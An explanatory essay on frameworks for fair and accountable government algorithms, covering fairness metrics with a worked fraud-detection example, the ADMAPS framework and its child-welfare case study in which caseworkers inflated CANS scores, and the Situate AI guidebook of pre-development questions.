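# Frameworks for making government algorithms fair and accountable, and whether they change what agencies do

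## Discretion, accountability and fairness in government algorithms

Government agencies in many countries use algorithms to help decide how they treat individual people. These algorithms are sets of rules or statistical models that turn records about a person into a score, a category or a recommendation. Child-protection offices use them to rank reports of abuse, benefit offices to choose which claims to check for fraud, and employment services to sort job seekers. Judges in some courts consult them when deciding whom to hold before trial. Over the past decade, scholars and governments have written frameworks meant to keep these algorithms fair and hold the agencies that run them accountable for the results. A framework may be a research model of how an agency works, a questionnaire that officials complete before launch, a public list of algorithms, a set of contract terms for suppliers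 or a procedure for audits. Agencies can adopt any of these without changing what they do, so evidence that an agency adopted a framework does not show that the framework had any effect.

### What sets a public agency apart

A parent under investigation by a child-protection office cannot move to another office the way a dissatisfied customer can change banks. Agencies also have legal duties that most firms do not. They must treat like cases alike, stay within their statutory powers, and for many decisions give reasons and allow an appeal. Their goals also conflict. A child-protection office is supposed to keep children safe and keep families together, and a benefit office should quickly pay everyone who qualifies while stopping fraud.

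In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) argue that agencies poorly and inconsistently define the outcomes they want to predict. A client's life can settle and fall apart several times, so it is hard to say when help has succeeded, and the data come from administrative files that staff often keep badly. Saxena and colleagues overstate the law when they add that using such aggregate records to predict one individual's behaviour is unconstitutional or illegal in most Western democracies. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, with cautions attached.

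The people who would use the scores are what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, public workers who deal directly with people and apply policy to their cases. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, wrote about police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. They meet citizens constantly and can greatly affect a person's life. They work with a good deal of independence, including discretion, the room to use judgment when applying a rule. They also work with too little time and information, often under threat, and face conflicting expectations because the public wants them to treat everyone the same and also to judge each case on its merits.

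Lipsky's main observation is that these workers cope by simplifying and falling into routines. Judges in big-city lower courts, with tens of thousands of cases a year, set bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background. Police officers go easy on offenders who seem sorry and treat disrespectful ones harshly. These shortcuts protect the worker, and Lipsky thought they harmed poor and minority clients most, because those clients depend most on public services and have the fewest resources of their own. Clients also have little say in what the job demands, because workers take their standards from other groups.

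A risk score resembles one of Lipsky's shortcuts, except that a developer writes it once and a whole agency applies it. It can limit an officer's ability to punish people for rudeness, but it can also make it harder for a caseworker to act on information that isn't in the file. When a worker departs from the algorithm's recommendation, the decision counts as an override. Override rates are hard to interpret because a low rate may mean that staff agree with the score or that they don't have time to challenge it.

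Discretion raises the question of who benefits from it. In *The State of Social Equity in American Public Administration*, Frederickson (2005) writes that scholars of public administration assumed for several generations that good management was equally good for everyone, and that the unrest of the 1960s made this assumption hard to keep. He argues that statutes are seldom precise enough to apply uniformly from case to case, so administrators have to interpret them and therefore share responsibility with lawmakers for unfair results. He wanted social equity, the fair distribution of services, burdens and treatment across groups, to stand as a "third pillar" beside efficiency and economy. His practical test is for administrators to ask whether a programme is effective, and then for whom.

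Stokan, Hatch and Overton (2023), in *Fifty years as the fourth pillar of public administration*, divide social equity into procedural fairness, access, quality and outcomes. A system can meet one of these and fail another. For example, a fraud model may put every claim through the same procedure and still concentrate its false accusations in one neighbourhood. The US National Academy of Public Administration's definition, quoted in *The construction of social inequity and the role of public bureaucracies*, also covers institutions that serve the public "directly or by contract", so an agency that buys its algorithm from a company is still responsible for equity.

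### Measuring fairness between groups

Computer scientists have developed numerical measures for Frederickson's follow-up question, and a small example shows the uses and limits of these measures. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 benefit claimants, and 20% of claims in group A and 10% in group B are irregular. A model catches 60% of the irregular claims in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

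| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 200 | 100 |
| Irregular claims flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 80 | 90 |
| All claims flagged | 200 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Irregular claims missed | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 15% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the model flags, which is 80 of 800 in group A and 90 of 900 in group B. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait. The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. The selection rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's, here 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75.

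*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces that ratio to the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.75 fails that test. But the rule comes from hiring, where being selected is a benefit. In a fraud check, being selected is a burden, so group A, which is flagged more often, is the disadvantaged group even though group B has the lower rate.

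On error rates, this model is perfectly even-handed. On precision it is not: a flag on someone in group B is wrong more often than it is right. Tuning cannot remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an identity ties these quantities together for any classifier, meaning any procedure that sorts people into flagged and unflagged. In the form that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives, with *p* for the group's true rate, it reads:

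false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of true cases caught

The product is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 for group A and 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.6 for group B, and both come to 0.10. The first term depends only on the true rate, which differs between the groups. If the false positive rate and the share caught are the same for both, the precision term must differ to compensate.

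Suppose the agency tries to repair the model by raising precision in group B to 60% as well, while still catching 60 of the group's 100 irregular claims. It can then wrongly flag only 40 honest claims instead of 90, a false positive rate of 4.4%, and an honest claimant in group A becomes more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B. If it instead keeps wrongly flagging 90 honest claims, it would need 135 correct flags to reach 60% precision, but group B contains only 100 irregular claims.

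Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the gap in true rates (10 points) multiplied by the difference between the share caught and the false positive rate (0.6 − 0.1), which gives the 5 points in the table. It closes only if the true rates match or the model is no better than chance. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits earlier work with the general result that, when true rates differ, no two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold together. Calibration, which is related to equal precision, means that a given score carries the same probability in every group.

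*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) recounts a well-known public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that its error rates differed between groups, while its maker, Northpointe, replied that the test was equally accurate across groups. Both could be right, because they were using different measures.

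*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) offers one way to have both equal error rates and equal precision. It assumes that people respond to how an institution classifies them, so true rates can change. Both conditions can then hold if the two groups end up behaving alike. But where compliance is generally more burdensome for one group, reaching that point requires different stakes for the two groups, such as heavier penalties for one. A government bound to equal treatment would struggle to defend that in court.

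So someone has to choose a fairness measure, and the choice depends on what happens after the algorithm flags a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives some guidance. For a screening test that only prompts a second look, equal rates of missed cases across groups may matter most. In detention decisions, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, so there is a stronger case for equal false positive rates. When an experienced reader interprets the score against a single threshold, the score is usable only if it is calibrated.

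The example also assumes that the true rates are known, and agencies rarely know them. A benefit office learns the truth mainly about the people it investigates. If it has investigated group A more heavily for years, its files will show more irregular claims in group A whatever the real difference, so the 20% and 10% may partly reflect how heavily the office investigated each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that researchers without data on real outcomes often use selection rates alone. It advises caution with such results in settings like criminal justice, where equal error rates may be what matters.

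### The system around the model

Every figure in the table describes the model's output, but what happens to a claimant also depends on the form she filled in, the clerk who coded it, the number of investigators the budget allows, the statute, the supplier's contract, and the caseworker reading the screen. In science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other, Rob Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault call this combination of people, artefacts, technical systems, institutions and ideas a data assemblage. Saxena and colleagues value the approach for exposing the politics of data systems but think it can miss the detail of street-level work. Their ADMAPS framework (Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector) aims to supply that detail.

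Selbst and colleagues use the same idea to criticize fairness research itself. They argue that employment and justice systems can be fair or unfair, but that calling a piece of software fair on its own is a category mistake. Computer scientists make this mistake because their training rewards abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The paper names five traps that result from abstraction.

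The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. One example is a pretrial risk score that comes with a guarantee of limited racial disparity. Judges follow such scores inconsistently, and if they depart from them more often for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may not hold in practice. Caseworkers can likewise change the outcome in the benefit example, even though the model stays the same. If they drop a quarter of the flags in group A and none in group B, each group faces 150 investigations and the selection rate ratio rises from 0.75 to 1. If they drop half of group B's flags and none of group A's, the ratio falls to 0.375.

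The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it does not fit. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French lighting equipment that failed in West Africa because its engineers had not considered how villages shared generators or paid for power. A risk model can fail in the same way when one court district adopts it from another.

The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture what fairness means. Procedure matters in law, so firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be lawful even though the outcome is the same. Even the four-fifths rule is only the first step of a legal test. The employer may then show that its selection method is job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff may answer with a less discriminatory alternative. Citizens also argue over and revise what fairness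 means, and a threshold in code tends to make one side's answer hard to change.

Technology also changes the institution that adopts it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resent it. They may also start to give more weight to whatever the score measures. A tool that predicts dangerousness shifts the emphasis of punishment from rehabilitation towards incapacitation, or keeping people off the streets, although no legislature voted for the change.

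The solutionism trap is failing to ask whether to build a system at all. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to work through the traps in reverse order, starting with this one. In the pretrial case, a county could compare the proposed score with its existing human process and with releasing people charged with non-violent crimes. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) reports that humanities scholars go further and call for "ethical refusal" of some systems.

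This argument is conceptual and draws on cases that others had studied. It leaves open a practical difficulty, which is that nobody can model everything around a tool. Selbst and colleagues admit this and settle for including at least one social element, such as the judge, alongside the technical one. The measures are still useful despite the traps, because without the table an agency would not know that most of its flags in group B are wrong.

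### Accountability, and checking as ritual

If fairness depends on choices made throughout an agency, someone has to be accountable for those choices. Public officials use the word "accountability" so loosely that it means little. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

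People dispute the last element. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though the forum need not actually impose them and they need not be formal. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but still gets results. An audit office typically exposes a problem and leaves parliament to press the minister.

By this test, a city that publishes a description of its fraud model is transparent but not accountable unless some body can question officials about it and act on their answers. Consulting claimants during design is not accountability either, because Bovens treats consultation as a valuable input to policy and accountability as a review of what the actor has already done. He concedes that the line is less sharp in practice, since officials who expect questions later may behave differently now. This effect is the strongest argument for impact assessments, which are structured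 reviews of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, normally done before anyone uses it. It also suggests that an assessment's value depends on who reads it and what that reader can do.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gives a reason to doubt that more checking means more accountability. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from hospitals to teaching, and calls its procedures "rituals of verification". Power argues that organisations rearrange themselves so that an auditor can inspect them. They build reporting systems and produce records, and their attention moves from their purpose to the records.

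Critics had complained about the spread of auditing for decades without slowing it, and Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, tries to explain why. He argues that staff who repeatedly produce an audit trail, the chain of documents that makes performance checkable, come to treat its contents as the facts, even when they know what it leaves out. Yet Power no longer regards the process as inherently harmful, because recording a value can give it a standing inside an organisation that it would otherwise lack. An office that has to report false positive rates by group, for example, must first find out what they are, though it may then concentrate on managing the figures and neglect the claimants. Power's model is theoretical, so it gives a reason to check whether a particular agency's audits have become ritual, but no evidence that they have.

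### Four levels of change

Officials and researchers who say that a framework "worked" can mean very different things, which a four-level scale helps to separate.

At the lowest level, an agency has completed the assessment, published the register entry or put the clause in the contract. Documents can show this but not much else. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded all 409 entries in Canada's federal AI register, but they did not audit the systems or observe anyone using them. They warn that registers may turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise", which is Power's worry applied to software.

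The next level is a change in the design, such as dropping a variable, moving a threshold, adding a route of appeal or abandoning the project. Cutting the mistaken flags in group B from 90 to 40 would be a change of this kind. To show it, a researcher needs versions of the system from before and after, with test results for both. To credit the framework, the researcher also needs dated records or interviews that link it to the change, since the developers may have planned the change anyway.

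The third level concerns staff decisions. Case records that pair each score with what the worker did can show whether overrides rose or fell, and for which clients. They seldom show why, and finding out requires observing staff in person. Saxena and colleagues spent eight months at a child-welfare agency, attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. Such fieldwork explains behaviour well but covers one agency at a time. Selbst and colleagues suggest a small pilot before full launch, partly to find out whether judges follow the scores.

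At the highest level, outcomes for people changed, with fewer honest claimants investigated or fewer children injured, for example. Showing that a framework caused this requires a comparison, because budgets, laws and caseloads also shift while it is taking effect. Researchers can get one by introducing a change in randomly chosen offices, or in some offices earlier than others. They also need to check a random sample of the people the model did not flag. An agency that investigates only flagged claimants can work out its precision, 60% and 40% in the example, but it will never find the 80 irregular claims it missed in group A or the 40 it missed in group B.

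## The ADMAPS framework and the child-welfare agency where it was tried

ADMAPS is a list of nine things to examine when a public agency uses an algorithm, grouped under three elements: human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making. Saxena and colleagues drew the list from three academic fields. They then used it to compare four tools that staff at a Wisconsin child-welfare agency worked with every day.

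### Three elements and nine dimensions

Each field, in their view, had a gap. Scholars of public administration knew a lot about discretion and bureaucracy, but many treated an algorithm as a finished product that workers must adapt to. Science and technology studies had the reverse problem and could miss the details of street-level work. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use and design computer systems, had identified the parts of algorithmic decision-making and had methods for building users' knowledge into a design. But their models took too little account of public bureaucracy and the discretion that social services depend on.

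Human discretion has three dimensions in ADMAPS: professional expertise, value judgments and heuristic decision-making. Expertise is what a worker knows from training and practice. Workers make value judgments when legitimate aims conflict, such as a family's needs and policymakers' demands. Heuristics are mental shortcuts that let an experienced worker pick out the few facts that matter in a case. Saxena and colleagues cite research in which such shortcuts beat models that weigh all the evidence, especially when information is missing. But since the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the question in 1954, most comparisons have found that simple formulas match or beat expert judgment. ADMAPS does not settle the question, and it treats room for discretion as a benefit.

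Bureaucratic processes cover resources and constraints, administration and training, and law and policy. Resources include money, staff time and, in child welfare, the number of good foster homes. Administration and training cover the agency's routines and how well it prepares its workers. Law and policy limit every decision and also shape the data. For example, when legislators required more people to report suspected abuse, they increased the number of cases and broadened the definition of abuse, so a model trained on the resulting files learns the new definition too.

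The dimensions of algorithmic decision-making are relevant data, type of decision support and degree of uncertainty. Relevant data is the information a sound prediction would need, which agencies often lack. Decision support can be predictive, estimating how likely an outcome is, or prescriptive, recommending what to do about it. Uncertainty is the part of the outcome that neither a person nor a formula can foresee. Saxena and colleagues consider algorithmic decision-making the easiest element for designers to change, so they want the algorithm to fit the workers and the bureaucracy.

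### Four tools at one agency

The agency, SaintA, is a private non-profit that served about 900 families and 1,300 children under contract to the state's Department of Children and Families, and had to use the department's tools. Saxena did his fieldwork there between August 2019 and March 2020 and attended 55 meetings. Fifteen were planning meetings, which staff hold in the first 45 days of a case. The other 40 were permanency consultations, where staff work out how to move a child from foster care to a lasting home with the parents, an adoptive family or a legal guardian. He then held 20 interviews with staff, each lasting 45 minutes to an hour.

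| Tool | What staff did with it | Who required it |
|---|---|---|
| CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths) | Scored a child's needs, which then determined services, level of foster care and foster parents' pay | The state |
| 7ei (Seven Essential Ingredients) | Scored a child and caregivers together in a meeting, on seven topics related to trauma, and followed the scores over time | The agency |
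| AST (Anti Sex-Trafficking Response) | Checked children over ten for warning signs and referred some to a specialist team | The state |
| LPS (Legal Permanency Status) | Rated the current placement good, fair or poor and recorded obstacles to a permanent home | The state |

Some of these tools look more like scored questionnaires than like the statistical fraud model in the previous section, and 17 of the 20 interviewees did not think of CANS or 7ei as algorithms until the interviewer prompted them. But the word still fits in a way that matters to families, because staff enter answers and a fixed procedure turns some of those answers into money, therapy or a referral.

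### How a mental-health score came to set pay

Academics developed the CANS questionnaire to help caseworkers, therapists and lawyers communicate and reach a shared understanding of a foster child's needs. It has 104 items in eight domains. The state later attached consequences to the answers. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes the result in more detail than the original paper.

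A caseworker completes CANS within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, answering questions about the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. Caseworkers are supposed to ask teachers and others who know the child, but they have too many cases to do so and usually ask only the foster parents.

The tool then recommends mental-health services, suggests a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and calculates what the state will pay the foster parents. The department linked pay to need because a child in serious distress takes more time and care, but this meant that foster parents' answers now affected their own income.

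Caseworkers repeat the assessment every six months. If the foster parents have taken the child to therapy and activities and the child has settled, the score falls and so does the pay. One supervisor said that some devoted foster parents got half the rate of others who put in no effort.

Many foster parents objected to a lower rate, and some had given notice because they could not afford to keep the child. Good foster homes were scarce, and repeated moves damage children, so caseworkers had a strong reason to keep the placement going. They raised the scores until the tool produced an acceptable rate. Workers could officially request an exceptional rate, but that took extra time and a supervisor's approval. Two data specialists said the agency also counted timely submission of CANS in caseworkers' yearly performance reviews. New staff learned from older colleagues how to adjust the answers.

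The inflated score also affected the child, because the same answers determine services. A case manager described children who were sent to therapy after a foster parent exaggerated their behaviour, and who did not understand why the therapist thought they were sad. The state paid for those sessions. Managers also used changes in CANS scores to judge whether a child was improving, so the falsified scores entered the child's record. Even honest scores could mislead them. The agency's clinical therapist pointed out that children often behave worse when they start to work through a trauma in therapy, which shows up as decline in their scores.

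Staff also sometimes changed the scores when CANS recommended a residential centre and none had room, so that the scores matched the group home or foster family that was available. One permanency consultant raised a child's scores ahead of the holiday season because the child fell into a severe depression at that time every year, and the form covered only the past 30 days.

Eighteen of the 20 interviewees acknowledged that caseworkers manipulated CANS to raise foster parents' pay, and eight saw nothing unethical or unsound in the decisions that followed. The programme director said that CANS was in effect a policy and that staff "interpret it and bend it however necessary" to make it work for people. This resembles the shortcuts Lipsky described, although those mostly protected the workers and these often protected a child's placement.

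This is still an unfair way to distribute public money, because the rate came to depend on how hard a foster parent pushed and how willing the caseworker was to go along. Two children with the same needs could get different scores, and their foster parents different pay. The researchers relied on staff accounts and observed meetings and did not analyse payment records, so it is unknown how much the scores rose.

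### 7ei and the refusal to produce a total

SaintA's managers had already built 7ei to spread trauma-informed care, which starts from what has happened to a child and treats difficult behaviour as a possible effect. At each meeting the team scores seven domains: the child's exposure to trauma, its impact, how well caregivers understand it, what triggers the child's distress, the child's relationships, the child's sense of identity and belonging, and support for the caregivers. If the score for emotional regulation falls, for example, the supervisor consults a clinical specialist and the team agrees on what to do next.

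The tool does not predict anything, and the agency's leaders refused to combine its seven scores into one index. They told the researchers that staff are more likely to manipulate an assessment when something depends on a single number, and they saw evidence of this every day with CANS.

The contrast is clear in the interviews. For each dimension, Saxena and colleagues counted the interviewees who described a positive or a negative effect of the tool.

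| Dimension | CANS | 7ei |
|---|---|---|
| Professional expertise | 80% negative | 85% positive |
| Value judgments | 75% negative | 70% positive |
| Heuristic decision-making | 80% negative | 85% positive |
| Relevant data | 70% negative | 90% positive |
| Type of decision support | 90% negative | 85% positive |
| Uncertainty | 70% negative | 80% positive |
| Resources and constraints | 40% positive, 70% negative | 60% positive |
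| Administration and training | 40% positive, 80% negative | 75% positive, 55% negative |
| Law and policy | 80% positive | 65% negative |

Eight people did find the initial CANS assessment useful as a baseline for a child's needs, and eleven said 7ei added work to an already heavy load.

The two tools' marks are reversed in the bottom row, law and policy. A positive mark there means that the law requires the tool, whereas in most other rows it means that the tool helps the worker. Many interviewees complained that the law requires CANS, and they resented having to keep using it when 7ei had no official standing.

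Staff had mixed feelings about AST. It sorts warning signs into "at-risk", "high-risk" and "confirmed", and the team must refer a child to specialists if it finds three at-risk signs or one high-risk or confirmed sign. Fourteen interviewees said the list had taught caseworkers to notice things they used to miss. But a referral takes the child away from a case manager who may have spent years earning the child's trust. A supervisor on the specialist team said the team was getting an influx of unnecessary referrals. In the terms of the previous section, she was describing low precision, though nobody in the study measured it.

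Avoiding predictions was not enough to win staff over to LPS. It only records the state of a placement, yet 16 interviewees were indifferent to it, and in 35 of the 40 consultations the team filled it in at the end as a formality. The definitions of a good, fair and poor placement were vague. A placement could be rated "good" because of a court date, even if the case then dragged on for three years. Judges and district attorneys controlled the outcome, and the team could do little about the obstacles it wrote down. Staff valued 7ei because a score led to something they could do themselves, such as planning an activity for a family or explaining the cause of an outburst to a foster mother.

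### The design guidelines

Saxena and colleagues end with nine guidelines for designers. They don't state most of the consequences for fairness, but several follow from what happened at SaintA and from how group measures work.

| Guideline | What it implies for fairness |
|---|---|
| Give several outputs instead of a single score. | Staff have less reason to push one number up or down. It also becomes harder to compare error rates between groups, because those need a clear yes or no. |
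| Offer results as suggestions and do not make them binding. | Workers can drop a mistaken flag. This is fair only if they do it as readily for one group as for another. |
| Account for uncertainty and leave room for judgment. | A family with a thin or contradictory file is less likely to suffer from a score that looks exact. |
| Design the tool for use by a team. | Colleagues can challenge one worker's prejudice, though families benefit less if nobody speaks for them in the meeting. |
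| Agree with stakeholders on which data to collect. | Parents could object to items that record only a worker's opinion of them, provided the agency invites them. |
| Let the system learn from expert users and their successful cases. | It will also learn any prejudices that the experts share. |
| Build in the agency's resources and limits. | Workers need not falsify a score to match the one available bed. But a tool that recommends only what exists stops recording what children lack. |
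| Avoid trade-offs between inputs that create ethical dilemmas, and check for gaming. | If pay did not depend on symptoms, foster parents of similar children could receive similar money whether or not they bargained. |
| If staff cannot manage the trade-offs, consider an approach without an algorithm. | The agency can ask whether a higher base rate or better training would treat people more fairly than any score. |

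The nine guidelines don't include comparing results between groups. An agency could follow them all and never find out that it sends children of one race to group homes more often than children of another race with the same needs. The guidelines rely heavily on the good judgment of staff, and Lipsky's account of how workers under pressure treat poor and minority clients is a reason to check that judgment with numbers.

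Saxena and colleagues say too little about the option of not building an algorithm. They give no test for when trade-offs have become unmanageable, and they do not say who should decide. SaintA could not have dropped CANS, because the state required it. Two years later Saxena and Guha were more doubtful about refusal, noting that agencies must show they use innovative, data-driven methods and that future contracts may depend on measured performance.

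### Testing the claim of validation

Saxena and colleagues write that the case study empirically validated ADMAPS. The framework was certainly useful for sorting what staff said. Asking separately about data and about bureaucracy helped expose the conflict between the two uses of CANS, which asking only about accuracy would not have revealed.

That doesn't validate the framework, though, because its nine categories are so broad that almost anything a caseworker might say about a tool would fit one of them. The researchers could have tested it more rigorously by using ADMAPS to predict, before the interviews, which tools staff would resist, or by having two teams code the same transcripts separately to see whether they agreed. Instead, Saxena made the initial codes and settled the unclear ones with his co-authors.

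The study's comparison of CANS and 7ei also cannot isolate the effect of using a predictive rather than a prescriptive tool, because the two differed in other ways. CANS came from the state and set people's pay. 7ei came from the agency's own leaders, had no money attached, and arrived with regular training, specialist supervision and meetings in which to use it. Staff might have liked CANS far better with the same support and no link to pay.

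The 20 interviewees were eight supervisors, six people from the permanency team, two case managers, two data specialists, a therapist and the programme director. The researchers chose experienced people because case managers turn over quickly. As a result, most of the testimony about gaming by caseworkers came from people in other jobs. The paper's appendix lists CANS as a daily tool for only 14 interviewees and LPS for only six. Others would have seen both tools in meetings, but a complaint from someone who watches a colleague fill in a form is weaker evidence than one from the person filling it in.

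Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Among 20 people, 80% is 16 and 75% is 15, but the paper twice prints 80% beside a count of 18 and prints 75% beside a count of 17. The share who named mental-health assessment as a use of CANS is 60% in the text and 65% in the appendix. These errors are small, and the contrast between the two tools holds whichever figures are correct, but they make it unwise to rely on a gap of five or ten points.

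Saxena and colleagues interviewed no parents, foster parents or children, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and they did not measure outcomes by race. These gaps matter more because the framework is concerned with fairness. The claim that 7ei led to better results for children rests on a separate published study, which they describe as independent and which linked 7ei to more stable placements. Many interviewees cited this study, but when the researchers asked for a copy, only the programme director could find it.

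On the four-level scale, no one can credit any change in this case to ADMAPS. Staff changed how they worked because of CANS and 7ei, which were both in use before the framework existed.

### Later studies of case notes and risk forms

The same group then looked for evidence that did not depend on interviews. In *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022) analysed 9,719 case-note entries about 310 families, written by the team that helps parents get their children back. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and asked caseworkers to check their reading of the 17 topics it produced. The notes contained a great deal of work that the earlier observations and interviews had not brought out, and that a tool designed around the official job description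 would ignore, such as arranging lifts to visits, chasing missed appointments and settling who could consent to a child's medical treatment.

They also tried to measure power from the verbs in caseworkers' notes. If a note says that one person "demanded" something of another, the method gives the person who demanded it a higher power score. The results varied with the type of family, which led them to question the common belief that caseworkers always hold the most power. The power measure is the weakest part of the study, because it gives a high score to a mother who refuses to speak to her caseworker, even though the caseworker wrote the note and the refusal may count against the mother in court.

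A study of a different risk form suggests that it could count against her in the score as well. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, researchers from the same group examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, or WARM, which more than 30 American states have adopted in some form. They compared the form with caseworkers' notes on the same families in 2,000 cases from Washington state. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk on that point in 31.5% of cases, and when they described economic hardship, it recorded no risk on that point in 27%. When the notes indicated that a child could protect himself or herself, the form still recorded at least moderate risk on that item 45% of the time.

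The researchers then asked which items best predicted the overall risk rating. The parent's cooperation with the agency had the largest effect, and each step towards "uncooperative" multiplied the odds of a higher-risk classification by about 1.5. Caseworkers score that item themselves, with no input from the parent. A parent who distrusts the agency, perhaps because of how it treated her before, therefore looks more dangerous in the assessment. The overall rating was also a caseworker's judgment, so the study shows what goes into caseworkers' ratings of risk but cannot show whether uncooperative parents harm their children more often.

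*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a larger set of SaintA's notes, with 12,391 entries on 462 families. This time the researchers gave the software starting words for four kinds of factor: risks in the family, protective factors, systemic problems such as rent and transport, and procedures such as court dates. Of the 19 resulting topics, eight concerned procedures and only four concerned risks in the family. They conclude that the child-welfare system is itself a source of risk to families, through close surveillance and decisions in which parents have little say. Because a family's troubles rise and fall during a case, they also doubt that a risk score from any single moment can describe the case.

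The topic counts show less than they appear to, because the researchers chose the starting words and sorted the topics into the four kinds themselves. But the work led them to advise against feeding case notes into predictive software, which developers might want to do because the notes contain more context than forms. The researchers warn that the notes also carry the biases of the people who write them. This was a change in the researchers' position. A year earlier they had presented notes as a promising basis for decision-support tools, and *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022), a summary of Saxena's doctoral research, describes notes as a way to add context to structured assessments.

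*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* applies ADMAPS to SaintA a second time. Its evidence overlaps too heavily with the original study's to be an independent confirmation. It draws on 80 observed meetings, up from 55, but its 20 interviewees have the same jobs and years of experience as those in the original study. Neither study includes families.

Its main contribution is to distinguish harm to the decision process from harm in the outcome. Caseworkers at SaintA did what Saxena and Guha call repair work, the extra labour of getting a bearable result from a faulty tool, and the agency gave them no time for it. Transparency did not help, because caseworkers could see every item in CANS and so could more easily work out which answers to change. The agency also had to store its case data in a state system and could not download the records to study its own practice. This hinders accountability,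 because an agency that cannot examine its own decisions will struggle to explain them to anyone else.

The second study is also more open about what 7ei required. SaintA paid for training, outside experts and long meetings, but the tool made no difference when a judge or district attorney opposed sending a child home. Saxena and Guha suggest that staff could lose faith in 7ei if that happened too often.

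### Who has used ADMAPS

Other researchers have taken up the framework in academic work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) lists it among general accounts of algorithms in decision-making. Das and colleagues used it to analyze Canada's federal AI register, and *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) applies it to government documents about Canadian visa processing.

No public agency is known to have adopted ADMAPS to design, buy or review an algorithm. This may be partly because the framework shows researchers what to examine but gives officials no questions to answer, no scores or thresholds, and no guidance on when in a project to apply it.

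## Guides for deciding whether an agency should build an algorithm

The last ADMAPS guideline is that an agency may be better off without an algorithm, but it includes no procedure for reaching that conclusion. Two later guides try to supply one. Officials would use both before anyone has trained a model, when an idea is still easy to drop. Waiting can be harmful, as when Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before discovering that the system had wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) argue that many such failures begin with the way an agency first defines the problem.

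### The Situate AI Guidebook

The guidebook is a set of 132 questions for staff to discuss when someone proposes a new tool. Kawakami and colleagues developed it between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. They approached 19 American state, city and county agencies, and four took part. The advocates came from three community groups. Some of the frontline workers were social-work graduate students with field experience, because the agencies could offer only a few of their own staff.

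Agency workers first described a time when their office had to decide about a tool. Then they and the advocates listed the questions they would want colleagues to discuss, before seeing what earlier participants had written. Between sessions, the researchers merged duplicate questions and regrouped the list, ending with four topics.

| Topic | Questions | Examples, paraphrased | Who should attend |
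|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | What evidence shows that the problem exists? If the tool worked perfectly, what problems would it create elsewhere? | Leaders, developers, frontline workers, community members |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? Can we agree on what fairness means here? | Developers, frontline workers, community members, legal experts |
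| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the meaning of a recorded term changed over time? Who should help decide which data to leave out? | Developers |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Who would be on the ideal team to monitor the tool, and who will actually do it? | Leaders, developers, frontline workers |

The data questions can expose problems that an accuracy test would miss. For example, child-welfare records may count a case as a "reunification" even though the child did not return to a parent. A model trained on those records would treat different events as the same success.

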